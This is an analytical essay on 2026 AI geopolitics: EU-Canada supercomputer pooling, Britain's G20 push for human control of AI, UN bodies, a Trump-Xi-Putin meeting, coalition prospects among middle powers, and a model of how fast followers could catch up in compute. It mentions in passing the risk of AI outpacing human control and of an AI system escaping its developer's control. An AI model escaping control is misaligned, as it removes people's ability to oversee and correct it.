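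On 30 October, Canada hosted EU leaders in Montréal, where they launched an "Alliance for the Future" and promised in a joint statement to work together on the infrastructure behind AI, from cloud computing to models (Canada and the European Union, 2026). The most concrete result for AI was that Canada became the 39th state in EuroHPC, the European programme for shared supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and companies will get access to JUPITER, a German machine that is one of the most powerful in the world, according to *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

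This is real pooling, but on a small scale. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 0.14% of the world's AI compute, and it serves climate scientists and chemists as well as AI developers. Loupia (2026) points out in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that even together, Europe and Canada don't catch up with the giant American data centres.

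### Britain, the G20 and the UN

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has chosen a different role, offering Britain to the UN General Assembly in September as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global standards for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

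Burnham became more urgent on 30 November, after a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. He read part of it to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

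Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that would call for people to be able to intervene, for developers to report incidents, and for independent safety checks. Getting the leaders to accept independent checks would be a big step, but G20 agreements aren't legally binding and need every member's consent, so the United States, China or Russia could block or dilute the text. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the plan needs support from both the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

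The UN has wider membership and even less power over the leaders. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI each year, and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it. It appointed the experts in February 2026 over American objections. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can order a government to do anything. They could still help followers by giving them a shared account of the risks that doesn't come from an American company. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* similarly argues that the UN lets more countries help shape common standards, even though it can't remove the inequality between them.

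*Breaking the deadlock*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026, gave a pessimistic assessment of all such efforts. It called global coordination close to impossible under present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first, and advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to cooperate afterwards. Preparing is sensible and fairly cheap, but the first crisis might be too small to change the leaders' minds, or so large that cooperation comes too late.

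### What Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. Putin told reporters afterwards that the three had discussed the opportunities and threats AI creates, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета.

China, Russia and the United States published no agreement on AI. Their joint declaration, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention it. The three countries promised to reform the UN, planned to supply more refined petroleum, and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for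 big power politics* that Trump had vowed earlier that day to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI.

They may have reached a private understanding, but there is no public evidence of one. The nuclear talks are the most likely starting point for an agreement, since they could cover AI in command systems. Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement of this kind in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia presumably had a seat in Shenzhen because of its warheads and Security Council veto, since it had very little AI capability to offer.

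### Could the four states share a coalition?

Israel, India and, through the EU, France all belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Brookings sees this as part of a pattern in which middle powers align with a framework from Washington when they haven't built their own, even as their trust in America falls. Pax Silica can make their supplies more secure, but it gives them no way to restrain the United States.

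A coalition of all four to pressure the leaders would probably fall apart. Israel would leave if the coalition targeted Washington, because it depends on American protection, and Russia depends on Chinese trade and would leave if the target were Beijing. A treaty that treated both leaders equally might lose both Israel and Russia. India would worry about anything that left China ahead, and it wouldn't want to give up Russian weapons or American technology to prove its loyalty to the group.

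France and Russia are also close to being enemies. In Montréal, the EU and Canada promised to increase pressure on Russia over Ukraine and defended the International Criminal Court. Three weeks later, Putin signed a declaration criticising the court. France could hardly share sensitive information about AI with a government it is helping Ukraine to fight.

The four might still all accept one narrow rule, that humans must control nuclear launches. France has formally promised this, while Russia and India have only made similar but looser public statements. All four would also benefit from an early warning if an AI system escaped its developer's control. They could do this inside a larger body without trusting one another much. The UN includes all of them, while the G20 leaves out Israel.

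### Do the leaders need anyone else?

The United States and China have about 82% of the AI compute acquired since 2022, but an agreement between them alone to stop AI development at some level might not last. How long it held would depend partly on how quickly a follower could reach that level.

Suppose that a paused leader has $R$ times a follower's compute. The follower's stock grows by a factor of $g$ a year, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by $h$ a year. The follower catches up after

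$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (g \times h)} \text{ years.}$$

The level to reach in the table is the American stock. The table uses $g = 3.3$, the world's growth rate, and $h = 3$, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for language models. A value of 1 means no growth for $g$ and no improvement for $h$.

| Follower | More chips only | Better methods only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with 1% of the world's compute | 3.6 years | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
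| Everyone except the two leaders, pooled | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |

These figures are rough, because a country's total stock of chips isn't the same as what it can devote to one model. Russia would take longer, because it has less than 1% and can't expand at the world's rate. Still, the figures suggest that two leaders could pause for a year or two without asking France or Russia, and that a longer pause would need limits on everyone's chips. The leaders would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to impose those limits, although all three have so far followed American rules.

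Some arms control agreements have survived without second-tier powers, and others have collapsed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and tested there until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the ban survived because neither was close to overtaking the two superpowers. The naval treaty of 1922 limited Japan to 60% of the American or British tonnage in large warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits soon collapsed because its navy was close enough in strength to the leaders' for its departure to matter. Among today's second-tier AI powers, only a large group with its own supply of chips would be close enough to the leaders to have a similar effect.

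Followers have also helped to enforce agreements. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India and joined other exporters, including the two superpowers, in a group that set common rules for nuclear sales. France took part even though it hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rules made bombs harder to build, but in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India. Suppliers can therefore enforce an agreement that a leader supports, but a determined leader can get them to make exceptions.

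Inspectors might be the most useful thing a second-tier power could offer. Neither the United States nor China will want the other's officials in its data centres, but both might accept engineers from a third country. Britain has the most experience of testing frontier models, but Burnham described it to the UN as America's closest ally, which gives China an obvious reason to ask for inspectors from another country.
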